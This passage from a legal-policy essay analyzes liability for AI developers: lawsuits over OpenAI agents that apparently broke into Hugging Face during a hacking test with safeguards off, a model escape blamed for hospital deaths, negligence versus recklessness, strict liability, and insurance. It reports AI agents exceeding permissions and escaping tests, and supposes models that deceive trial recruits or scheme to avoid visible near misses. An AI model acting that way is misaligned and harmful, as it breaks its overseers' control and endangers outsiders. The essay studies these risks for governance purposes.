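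Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Attorney General Bonta also calls OpenAI's public promises about safety deceptive. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control". But as Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) points out, the Guardian's report does not explain what the 80 incidents are. They could range from break-ins to agents that briefly exceeded their permissions, so the number proves little by itself.

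OpenAI replied that Bonta seemed to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The first point is a weak legal defense. *The T.J. Hooper* established that a whole industry can be careless, and it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every lab has identified it, unless they did so only after the break-in.

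Both cases are at an early stage, and everything in the two complaints remains an allegation.

### Why neither is a negligence case

Hugging Face is the obvious company to bring a negligence claim. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that LASST sued because Hugging Face was not acting, for "structural reasons". Even if Hugging Face did sue for negligence, it would face the rule against compensating purely financial losses.

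LASST has a different problem because it was not hacked. It therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party challenge a business practice that breaks some other law if that party lost money or property because of it. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the break-in. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. OpenAI might answer that explaining AI accidents is LASST's usual work, so the break-in did not divert its staff.

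LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It isn't asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not give private plaintiffs. Whitmer hopes such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. But the order would mostly require OpenAI to obey a law that already applies to it, without specifying a better sandbox, a monitor or a rule for stopping a run.

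Bonta sues on behalf of the public and does not need to show that anyone injured the attorney general's office. The state wants changes to OpenAI's business practices, the profits from the practices it calls unlawful, and civil penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law a penalty can be up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be

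80 × $2,500 = $200,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted every deceptive message to consumers as a separate violation, and on that basis the penalties could be enormous. OpenAI's safety promises could therefore cost it much more than its agents' hacking.

The word "knowingly" also matters legally to the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held that lead paint manufacturers were liable for a public nuisance only if they had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use inside homes. A claim that OpenAI was merely careless would fit that precedent less well.

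As a result, these two cases may never establish how much care a developer should take. A judge could rule against OpenAI because of what its staff knew or what it told the public, without deciding how companies should run hacking tests.

### Hacking laws and autonomous hackers

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is hard to apply to an escaped agent because it mostly punishes *intentional* access. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, August 2026) argued that prosecutors might still use a provision that refers to recklessness. It reasoned that a company recklessly disregards a known risk if it tells a very capable model to exploit software flaws, turns off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet.

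This theory overlooks half of the provision, which applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite also involved intentional access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a self-copying program that spread much further than he expected and crashed computers across the country. He had not meant to cause damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), Porsche deliberately sent a software update that allegedly damaged customers' cars. OpenAI, by contrast, did not mean its agents to enter Hugging Face.

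The CFAA also lets victims sue for their losses, which would avoid the problem of purely financial harm. But it bars civil suits over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A developer would surely argue that a badly contained model falls under that exception.

English law leaves a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense only if they intend to gain unauthorized access. Other sections cover reckless damage, but only by someone who knows that the act is unauthorized. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) therefore asks whether Parliament should make it an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of real-world cyber harm. Such an offense would fit what seems to have happened in July much better than the existing ones do.

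### What AB 316 changes

A California law, AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada made a similar argument before a Canadian tribunal in 2024, suggesting in effect that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own bad advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

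LASST relies on AB 316 because OpenAI might otherwise argue that its agents, not the company, hacked Hugging Face. AB 316 bars that defense, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else's carelessness. The law should be more useful to a victim who sues for negligence. The families of the hospital patients, for instance, would not have to show that anyone knew the model would escape, and the company could not argue that the model acted autonomously.

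### What the chatbot cases have decided

Most lawsuits against AI developers concern conversations with chatbots rather than AI systems escaping control. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling a harmful product safe. The states also mention agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of agents.

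Lawsuits against AI developers can loosely mix allegations of carelessness and knowledge, as Florida's complaint against OpenAI does. In a single paragraph, the Florida Attorney General blames the company's "careless introduction" of ChatGPT and says that it acted "despite knowing the danger". A federal judge has since returned the case to state court, without addressing whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty of care or caused any harm (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late September, the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

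Private plaintiffs are more likely to allege negligence explicitly. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced negligence suits against OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old and over damage to users' mental health. One California court is already handling many of the group's earlier cases together.

The best-known ruling on such claims came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including negligence. The judge accepted that the company could owe its users a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output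 is protected speech. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true. No jury will decide it either, because the parties later agreed to settle.

OpenAI won a defamation case the same year. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge rejected his claim, partly because he had no evidence of what OpenAI should have done differently. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system known to make things up. The judge replied that this rule would make OpenAI liable however careful it was, which is strict liability rather than negligence. The journalist had not believed the false statement, so Walters could not show that it had harmed him.

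*Walters* is one trial court's decision in a defamation case, and a judge might rule differently on a model that can shut down hospitals. But it suggests that a plaintiff suing over a catastrophe would have a much better chance if they could name an affordable precaution the developer skipped than if they showed only that the developer knew its model was dangerous.

Duty is hardest to establish when a user attacks somebody else. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked constitutional free speech protection, a defense the widow disputes. British Columbia has sued OpenAI on a similar theory, claiming that a warning to police could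 have prevented a school shooting there. The closest precedent is probably *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist who realizes that a patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. But a therapist has only a few dozen patients and knows them well, so judges would have to decide whether a company with hundreds of millions of users is in a comparable position, and whether it matters if its software had already flagged the conversation.

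### Is "negligence" too mild a word?

Unlike Menlove, whose neighbors warned him about his haystack, the leaders of AI companies have issued the warnings themselves. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits collected many of those warnings in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors in November that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. The nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. No defendant had responded by November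 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

People who say such things and keep building look reckless, not merely negligent. The quotations are strong evidence that they are aware of a risk, but recklessness also requires the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable.

Whether the risk is substantial takes a little more work. Amodei's 25% refers to the future of AI as a whole, which depends on rivals, governments and criminals as well as on Anthropic. But if Anthropic accounted for only a hundredth of it, its share would still be

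0.01 × 25% = 0.25%

or 1 in 400. No regulator would let an airline or a chemical plant impose a 1-in-400 chance of killing millions of people.

The dispute is about whether developers are justified in taking a known risk. They can reply that advanced AI may cure diseases and make people much richer, which could be reason enough. Matthew Platkin, the nonprofits' lawyer, went too far in a statement that Sommer (2026) reposted, calling it "patently illegal" to release a product that a company knows to be "unsafe in any respect", since every carmaker sells products that it knows will kill some people. But AI developers differ from a surgeon who operates on a dying patient, because the patient agrees to the risk and gets the benefit, whereas most people exposed to the risks of frontier AI have not agreed to them.

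Developers also say that they are safer than whoever would replace them. Suppose a company believes that the risk of disaster is 19% if it keeps working and 20% if it stops and less careful rivals take over its staff and customers. If its figures are right, it makes the world slightly safer by continuing. But its rivals can all make the same argument, and they can't all be the most careful. This is also not usually a legal excuse, since a speeding driver is still liable even if somebody worse would otherwise have taken the car.

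I would separate two charges that people often treat as one. The first is that building frontier models at all is reckless, which depends on disputed estimates of risk and benefit that a judge has no good way to settle. The second is that a particular company ran a particular test recklessly. The great benefits of AI are almost irrelevant to this second charge, because OpenAI could have pursued all of them with a monitor watching its hacking tests. The charge depends on whether somebody understood the danger to outsiders and went ahead anyway. On the evidence published so far, negligence is the safer description of the July break-in, and recklessness is a serious possibility for the decision in June to let the run continue.

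Another reason not to rest a charge of recklessness mainly on executives' speeches is that executives will stop giving public warnings if those warnings become the best evidence against them, and the public will know less.

### What depends on the label

LASST and California are not suing for damages, so whether they allege negligence or recklessness has little direct effect on the money at stake. The choice would matter much more if a model had killed people.

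California's section 3294 doesn't allow punitive damages for ordinary negligence. A plaintiff must prove something worse by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than applies to the rest of the case. Because a company's liability for these damages depends on the involvement of senior staff, an on-call engineer's recklessness in letting a test continue would probably not be enough, and the company could avoid punitive damages much as BP did.

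Insurance, however, can give victims a reason to allege carelessness rather than something worse. Under California's Insurance Code, an insurer need not pay for a loss caused by the policyholder's "wilful act", but must pay for one caused by negligence. Courts generally read "wilful" to require more than recklessness, and they do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages. If the company that caused the hospital deaths had little money of its own, the patients' families might collect more by proving that it was careless than by proving that it knew people would die.

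The label also affects prosecutions, although so far they are only a possibility. Florida has widened its investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the reasons for every decision to weaken a safeguard, because a documented analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. That advice is sensible for a company whose analysis is sound, but the same record would prove that the director who read the engineer's memo and started the test that evening knew about the risk.

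If a company fails to examine a gateway and a model escapes through it, whether the company has committed a crime may depend on what the model reaches. If the model shuts down a hospital and patients die, prosecutors can consider manslaughter, for which criminal negligence may be enough. If it only copies another company's files, they have to use hacking laws that require somebody to have intended the intrusion.

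## Can liability deter harms too large for a company to pay for?

No court can make a company pay more than it has. This limit rarely matters when a chatbot injures one user, but some feared AI disasters would cost more than many developers are worth. Economists worked out the consequences of this limit decades ago, mostly for nuclear plants and chemical factories. Some reformers now want AI developers to pay for every catastrophe they cause, while others want to shield them from certain lawsuits.

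### Care and activity

The harm an activity does depends on how carefully people do it and on how much of it they do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that negligence law controls only how carefully people act. A taxi driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing to the pedestrians he still occasionally hits. His fares therefore leave out the cost of those accidents, and people take too many rides. Under strict liability he would pay for every accident, so fares would rise and passengers would take only the rides that were worth the full cost.

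Suppose a developer expects to earn $30 million from releasing a model. Even with every reasonable precaution, the remaining risk costs outsiders $50 million on average. Under negligence, the developer releases the model because it owes nothing unless a court considers the release itself careless. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $20 million, so it would hold the model back unless customers agreed to pay more.

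Strict liability, unlike negligence, weakens potential victims' incentive to limit their own exposure to risk. Pedestrians who always receive compensation have no financial reason to walk less beside busy roads, and a hospital sure of compensation has less reason to keep AI agents away from its equipment. Shavell proved that no rule based on care and harm can get everyone's level of activity right. The choice between strict liability and negligence therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. For frontier AI, limiting developers' activity is presumably more important, since most of the people at risk could do little to avoid that risk.

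US courts apply strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, but usually only to uncommon ones. Shavell (2018) argues against that limit in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. The limit could soon matter for AI. Ramakrishnan expects so many companies to build models with dangerous abilities that courts will struggle to call the activity uncommon.

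### The Cutter case

In April 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a California company, sold polio vaccine in which some of the virus was still alive. The vaccine led to about 200 cases of paralysis and ten deaths. The families of two children sued, and in 1958 the jury in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* found that the company had not been negligent. But the judge had told the jurors that even a careful seller implicitly promises that its product is fit for use. The jurors held Cutter liable for breaking that promise, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1960.

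Under negligence alone, the two children would have received nothing, and Cutter would have had no financial reason to test its vaccine more thoroughly than a reasonable company would. The jury instead applied a form of strict liability, which compensated the children and gave every vaccine maker a reason to look for better tests than the government required. It also exposed vaccine makers to claims over injuries they might have been unable to prevent. The physician Paul Offit argued in *The Cutter Incident* (2005) that this kind of liability helped drive companies out of the vaccine business.

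In 1986 Congress moved most claims over vaccine injuries to a public compensation program. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims receive about 85% of what the program pays out, compared with roughly half in ordinary injury lawsuits, where the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A program like this would have served Cutter's victims well. But it takes most of the financial pressure off the manufacturer, so safety depends much more on the regulator.

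### When the harm exceeds the company's worth

Cutter's victims could collect because the company could pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers companies that are "judgment proof", meaning they don't have the money to pay what a court orders. A firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident like a $30,000 one, because it loses everything either way. It therefore takes too little care and takes on too much risky activity.

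Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $200 million precaution would halve that risk. On average, the precaution saves society

0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million

but under strict liability it saves the developer only

0.0005 × $50 billion = $25 million

The developer skips the precaution, although it is worth two and a half times what it costs.

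Negligence gives the developer a somewhat stronger incentive. Under strict liability, a precaution only makes it less likely that the developer will have to pay. Under negligence, a developer that takes due care escapes liability altogether, even if the disaster happens. If a court would have required the precaution, taking it therefore saves the developer

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

That is twice as much, but still only a quarter of the cost. The precaution would be worthwhile only for a developer worth at least $200 billion under negligence, or $400 billion under strict liability. Google's parent company and Meta are worth more than that. But much of a technology company's value consists of expected future profits, and a catastrophe could eliminate those before any victim received compensation.

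Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a precaution would make the disaster smaller rather than less likely. A developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under a negligence rule, it might survive by persuading a jury that it had been careful. Its lawyers could then tell executives that good testing might one day save the company, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

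This advantage depends on courts recognizing careful conduct. If a company expects a jury to blame it for any disaster, however careful it has been, it is in effect already under strict liability.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, drafted the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* as a model bill for US states. It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole harm and could then recover a share from the others. A developer that let people download a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Ordinary users, startups and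 universities would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to customers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. Under strict liability, they would not have to. Strict liability would also make developers consider whether to build a model at all. The bill summarized in the document covers training as well as release, so it would apply to a model that escaped from an internal test.

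However, the escape that killed sixty hospital patients would not meet the bill's threshold for deaths. The families would have to show that it significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or else go back to proving negligence.

The bill does little about companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. It doesn't require them to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of money, so the developer in the example would still save only $25 million by taking the precaution and would skip it. The bill would therefore deter a billion-dollar disaster much better than a trillion-dollar one.

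Europe is also extending strict liability to AI. From December 9, 2026, member states must apply the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when a case is too technical for the victim to prove one. There is no cap on damages.

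But the Directive covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, so the families of the hospital patients probably could not use it against a developer whose unreleased model escaped. Only individuals can claim under it, so a hospital could not recover its own losses. Unless a member state chooses otherwise, a manufacturer is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For the least predictable failures of AI, that defense brings the Directive close to a negligence standard. The Directive also doesn't require developers to buy insurance, so it doesn't solve the problem of trillion-dollar harms that a developer could not pay for.

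### Charging for near misses

Since nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, Weil proposes in *Your AI Breaks It?* to collect them earlier, by combining strict liability with punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of an uninsurable catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that struggles to recruit patients for a drug trial honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Punitive damages would also charge the company for deploying a system that would deceive people and might have done something far worse.

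The size of the charge depends on how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. The developer in the example can pay $50 billion of a $1 trillion harm, which leaves $950 billion unpaid. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, each one should carry punitive damages of

$950 billion ÷ 1,000 = $950 million

The developer can afford that. With a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, it should expect about one near miss, and a precaution that halves both risks now saves it $475 million in punitive damages on top of the original $25 million. The total saving of $500 million equals the precaution's value to society, so the developer buys it.

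If there are only ten near misses for each catastrophe, each should cost the developer $95 billion, but it can pay only $50 billion. The precaution then saves the developer about $275 million, so it would still spend $200 million on this precaution, but not $300 million on an equally effective one. Weil accepts that if warnings are rare, his plan may fail for the most extreme risks and governments may have to approve models before release.

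The plan also assumes that whatever prevents near misses will prevent catastrophes. But a developer could reduce its liability by teaching its models not to misbehave in small, visible ways, and Weil acknowledges that a scheming model might cause no near misses at all. His proposal therefore works better against clumsy models that fail often than against scheming ones.

American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the drug trial's victims had suffered $1 million in harm, punitive damages of $950 million would be 950 times the ordinary damages. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Finally, punitive damages require a victim with a valid claim, and the break-in at Hugging Face may not have produced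 one.

### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957 and responded with the Price-Anderson Act. Today the operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Nobody in the industry has to pay for harm beyond that limit, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. After a serious accident, the operators give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The operators also bear the costs that would otherwise fall on their suppliers.

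*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that frontier AI developers face a similar regime of strict, capped and exclusive liability, with compulsory insurance. The regime would cover events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a cap set well above a company's assets, with insurance up to that level, would put more money at stake than unlimited liability does now. Developers would also pay regular premiums for the risk of an unlikely disaster. This matters because the companies that race ahead may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

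Trout doubts that raising the cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful. In the worked example, even $200 billion is not enough. A fair premium for that much cover would be

0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million

and the precaution would halve it, saving the developer $100 million. That is four times what it saved without insurance, but still only half the cost of the precaution. The cover would have to reach $400 billion before the lower premium paid for the precaution. A sole insurer might get around this by refusing to cover anyone who skipped the precaution, since it would save money on claims without having to pay for the precaution itself.

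A pool would also be harder to build for AI. In the United States, the operators of more than 90 reactors share the cost of an accident. If five AI developers had to contribute equally to a $200 billion fund, each would owe $40 billion, most of what the developer in the example is worth. And the nuclear limit is low. Japan's government expects the 2011 Fukushima disaster to cost more than ¥20 trillion, many times the American fund.

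Weil rejects a cap on liability for AI, arguing that a cap makes sense if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. Engineers also know how to run a nuclear plant safely, and nobody can yet say the same of a very powerful AI system. That is a good reason not to rely on a cap alone, but a weaker reason to prefer unlimited liability, because a company can't pay more than it has.

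Governments could instead license only companies rich enough to pay for the harm they might do. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A rule requiring enough assets to cover a $1 trillion harm would shut out nearly every company.

### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Shavell found that compulsory insurance leads a company to take the right amount of care if the insurer can check its precautions and base the premium on them. If the insurer can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take any care. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. An insurer can easily check whether the plant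 has a particular safety device, but may not know how well the utility trains its operators. The utility might then spend less on training than it would have if it were uninsured and had its own $200 million at risk.

Much of an AI developer's safety depends on how its staff behave rather than on the tools they have. An insurer could confirm that a company has a monitor on its hacking tests, but would find it harder to tell whether staff take the alerts seriously.

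Liability's record in other industries is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews it in detail, though Trout now works for a company that insures AI. Some of the best evidence that inability to pay causes harm comes from oil and gas. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that when Texas made drillers post financial guarantees, small companies did much less environmental damage, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that as liability for long-term hazards grew, businesses moved risky work into small companies with little to lose. An AI developer might likewise move its most dangerous tests to a subsidiary or a contractor. The Future of Life Institute's bill addresses part of this problem by covering any company that manages the developer's work from day to day.

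Trout also describes insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or helped policyholders avoid liability through superficial compliance. Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent for AI. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods reported in 2022 that lawyers often direct the response to a computer break-in, and sometimes tell investigators not to write down their findings or recommend improvements because a court might later see them.

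The nuclear industry did better. Its insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and one insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to police itself. Once, when a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Nuclear companies had an unusually strong reason to watch one another, because a single accident could turn the public against all of them and require all of them to pay.

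Trout concludes that insurance improves safety most when accidents are rare and very large and the victims are not customers, since those victims can't respond to an unsafe product by taking their business elsewhere. For AI, Trout recommends one specialized insurer that covers only catastrophes, ideally owned jointly by the developers. A developer could not meet the insurance requirement with an insurer that it alone owns.

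Compulsory insurance is the most promising of the proposed remedies, but insurers would have a difficult job. An insurer would need engineers who can judge frontier models, and contracts that let those engineers inspect the laboratories. It would also have to set premiums without a record of past claims, for a technology that changes within months. Until an insurer can do that, a compulsory policy might help victims without making developers safer.

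### The benefits that liability might suppress

Strict liability might lead a developer to withdraw a useful medical chatbot, and the problem is worse when most of a model's benefits go to strangers. Suppose a model that finds software flaws would earn its developer $1 million. Criminals would use it to cause $2 million in harm, but it would also prevent $20 million in harm from attacks on people who had never heard of it. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $1 million, so it would withdraw the model even though the public would be much better off with it.

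In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies to the general objection by arguing that if AI's benefits outweigh its risks, customers will pay higher prices to cover the liability. That works for benefits the customers receive, but not for the $20 million in benefits that goes to strangers. Weil would cover those benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes.

Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies would work, because a general grant would not change how a developer treats a particular request. If a user asks for code that somebody might misuse, even a heavily subsidized developer has a reason to refuse, since it would be liable for the harm but gains little of the benefit. Only a subsidy for that specific ability would help, and no legislature could write one for every use of a general-purpose model. Restricting strict liability to very dangerous abilities doesn't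 fully solve the problem either. The ability to attack a power grid without human help might count as very dangerous, but it is much less clear whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code should.

The objection is strongest for models that customers use and weakest for internal tests, because nobody outside a company benefits from a gateway that the company's engineers failed to inspect.

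### Shielding developers who accept oversight

Ball would reduce liability in return for supervision. A government would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards, and developers could choose to join one and accept yearly audits. Nobody could then sue a certified developer for injuries caused by users' misuse of its models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body ignored violations, the government could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. That should discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

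Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. People who lose money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks a company that sells intelligence should not be liable for everything people do with it. Ball also fears that one badly reasoned verdict could set American developers back months in their competition with China. But Ball accepts that the liability shield should not cover escapes, such as when a model breaks out of a test and starts defrauding people.

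Suppose the whole $1 trillion risk in the worked example came from misuse. Lawsuits would give the developer too little reason to take the $200 million precaution, so society would give up little deterrence in this exchange, and it would gain a lot if the auditors insisted on the precaution. But for the same reason, the shield would save the developer only $50 million in expected liability for the catastrophe. The developer would join only if protection from smaller, more common lawsuits was worth at least another $150 million. Liability works best in those smaller cases, because the company can pay. A shield limited to the largest harms would weaken deterrence less, but it would not persuade many developers to join.

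Victims would also be worse off under Ball's plan. Someone injured because a certified developer was careless, but not grossly careless, could sue only the criminal, and the plan has no compensation fund like the one for vaccines.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a similar exchange. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary skeptical of leaving AI safety to the courts, warns that companies may respond to new rules with "accountability theatre", producing paperwork instead of safety. Private audits could fail in the same way unless auditors can inspect the models directly.

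### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan worries that companies will avoid experiments whose results could help a victim sue, and this problem applies to every form of liability. Under strict liability a company is liable however careful it was, but a report of a danger may still help victims prove that the model caused the harm. Companies therefore have a reason not to look for dangers and to keep quiet about any they find, under strict liability as well as negligence. Ramakrishnan considers this especially dangerous for AI because the developers employ most of the people who could discover the risks, and nobody yet understands the worst risks well.

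Liability can even encourage new risks after an accident. Suppose a company worth $50 billion causes $60 billion in harm and expects to lose the case in two years. If it waits, its shareholders end up with nothing. If it rushes out a dangerous model with a one-in-four chance of earning $30 billion, they have a one-in-four chance of keeping $20 billion after the company pays the victims. If the gamble fails, any further harm costs them nothing because the company is already bankrupt. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection, and worries that a developer in financial trouble might respond by racing faster.

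He suggests several laws that would penalize companies and their leaders for failing to investigate harms. A company that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not made a reasonable effort to find and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. Executives might respond to the threat of losing their own homes and savings even when the company's liability no longer influenced them. Shavell suggested criminal penalties for a similar reason, since people who can't pay can still go to prison.

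Even so, Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability could fully offset developers' incentive not to investigate their models. In 2024 he recommended relying on injury law, partly because AI was not yet very dangerous. He now argues that governments should require developers to investigate their models and let independent experts check their work before anyone gets hurt.

Cutter's history supports him. Before the disaster, the company had found live virus in several batches of vaccine and thrown them away. Federal rules did not require it to report these failures, so the government didn't know that Cutter was having trouble killing the virus. The jury's verdict came almost three years after the children fell ill. A duty to report failed batches could have alerted the government before any child received the vaccine.

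## What care do safety laws and company frameworks require?

Unlike Cutter in 1955, frontier developers now have some reporting duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require them to report some dangers and publish their safety procedures, and the European Union has broader rules. But the American laws focus heavily on disclosure, and a law can require a company to disclose its precautions without requiring them to be adequate.

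### From reasonable care to disclosure

California came close to requiring reasonable care by statute. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. The protocol would have had to include precautions that satisfied the developer's "duty to take reasonable care" not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage.

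An earlier draft of California's AI safety bill required the stricter "reasonable assurance", which suggests a developer must show that its model is safe. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that many of the late changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

SB 1047 also listed factors for courts to consider when judging a developer's care: the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated its risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so matching its rivals would not have been enough to clear a developer, just as it was not enough to clear the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power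 used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, that would be up to $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of SB 53.

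California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify how good the precautions must be. Its opening findings mention developers "taking due care", but the findings are not enforceable.

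A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or report required information, for misleading the public, or for breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before late amendments, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

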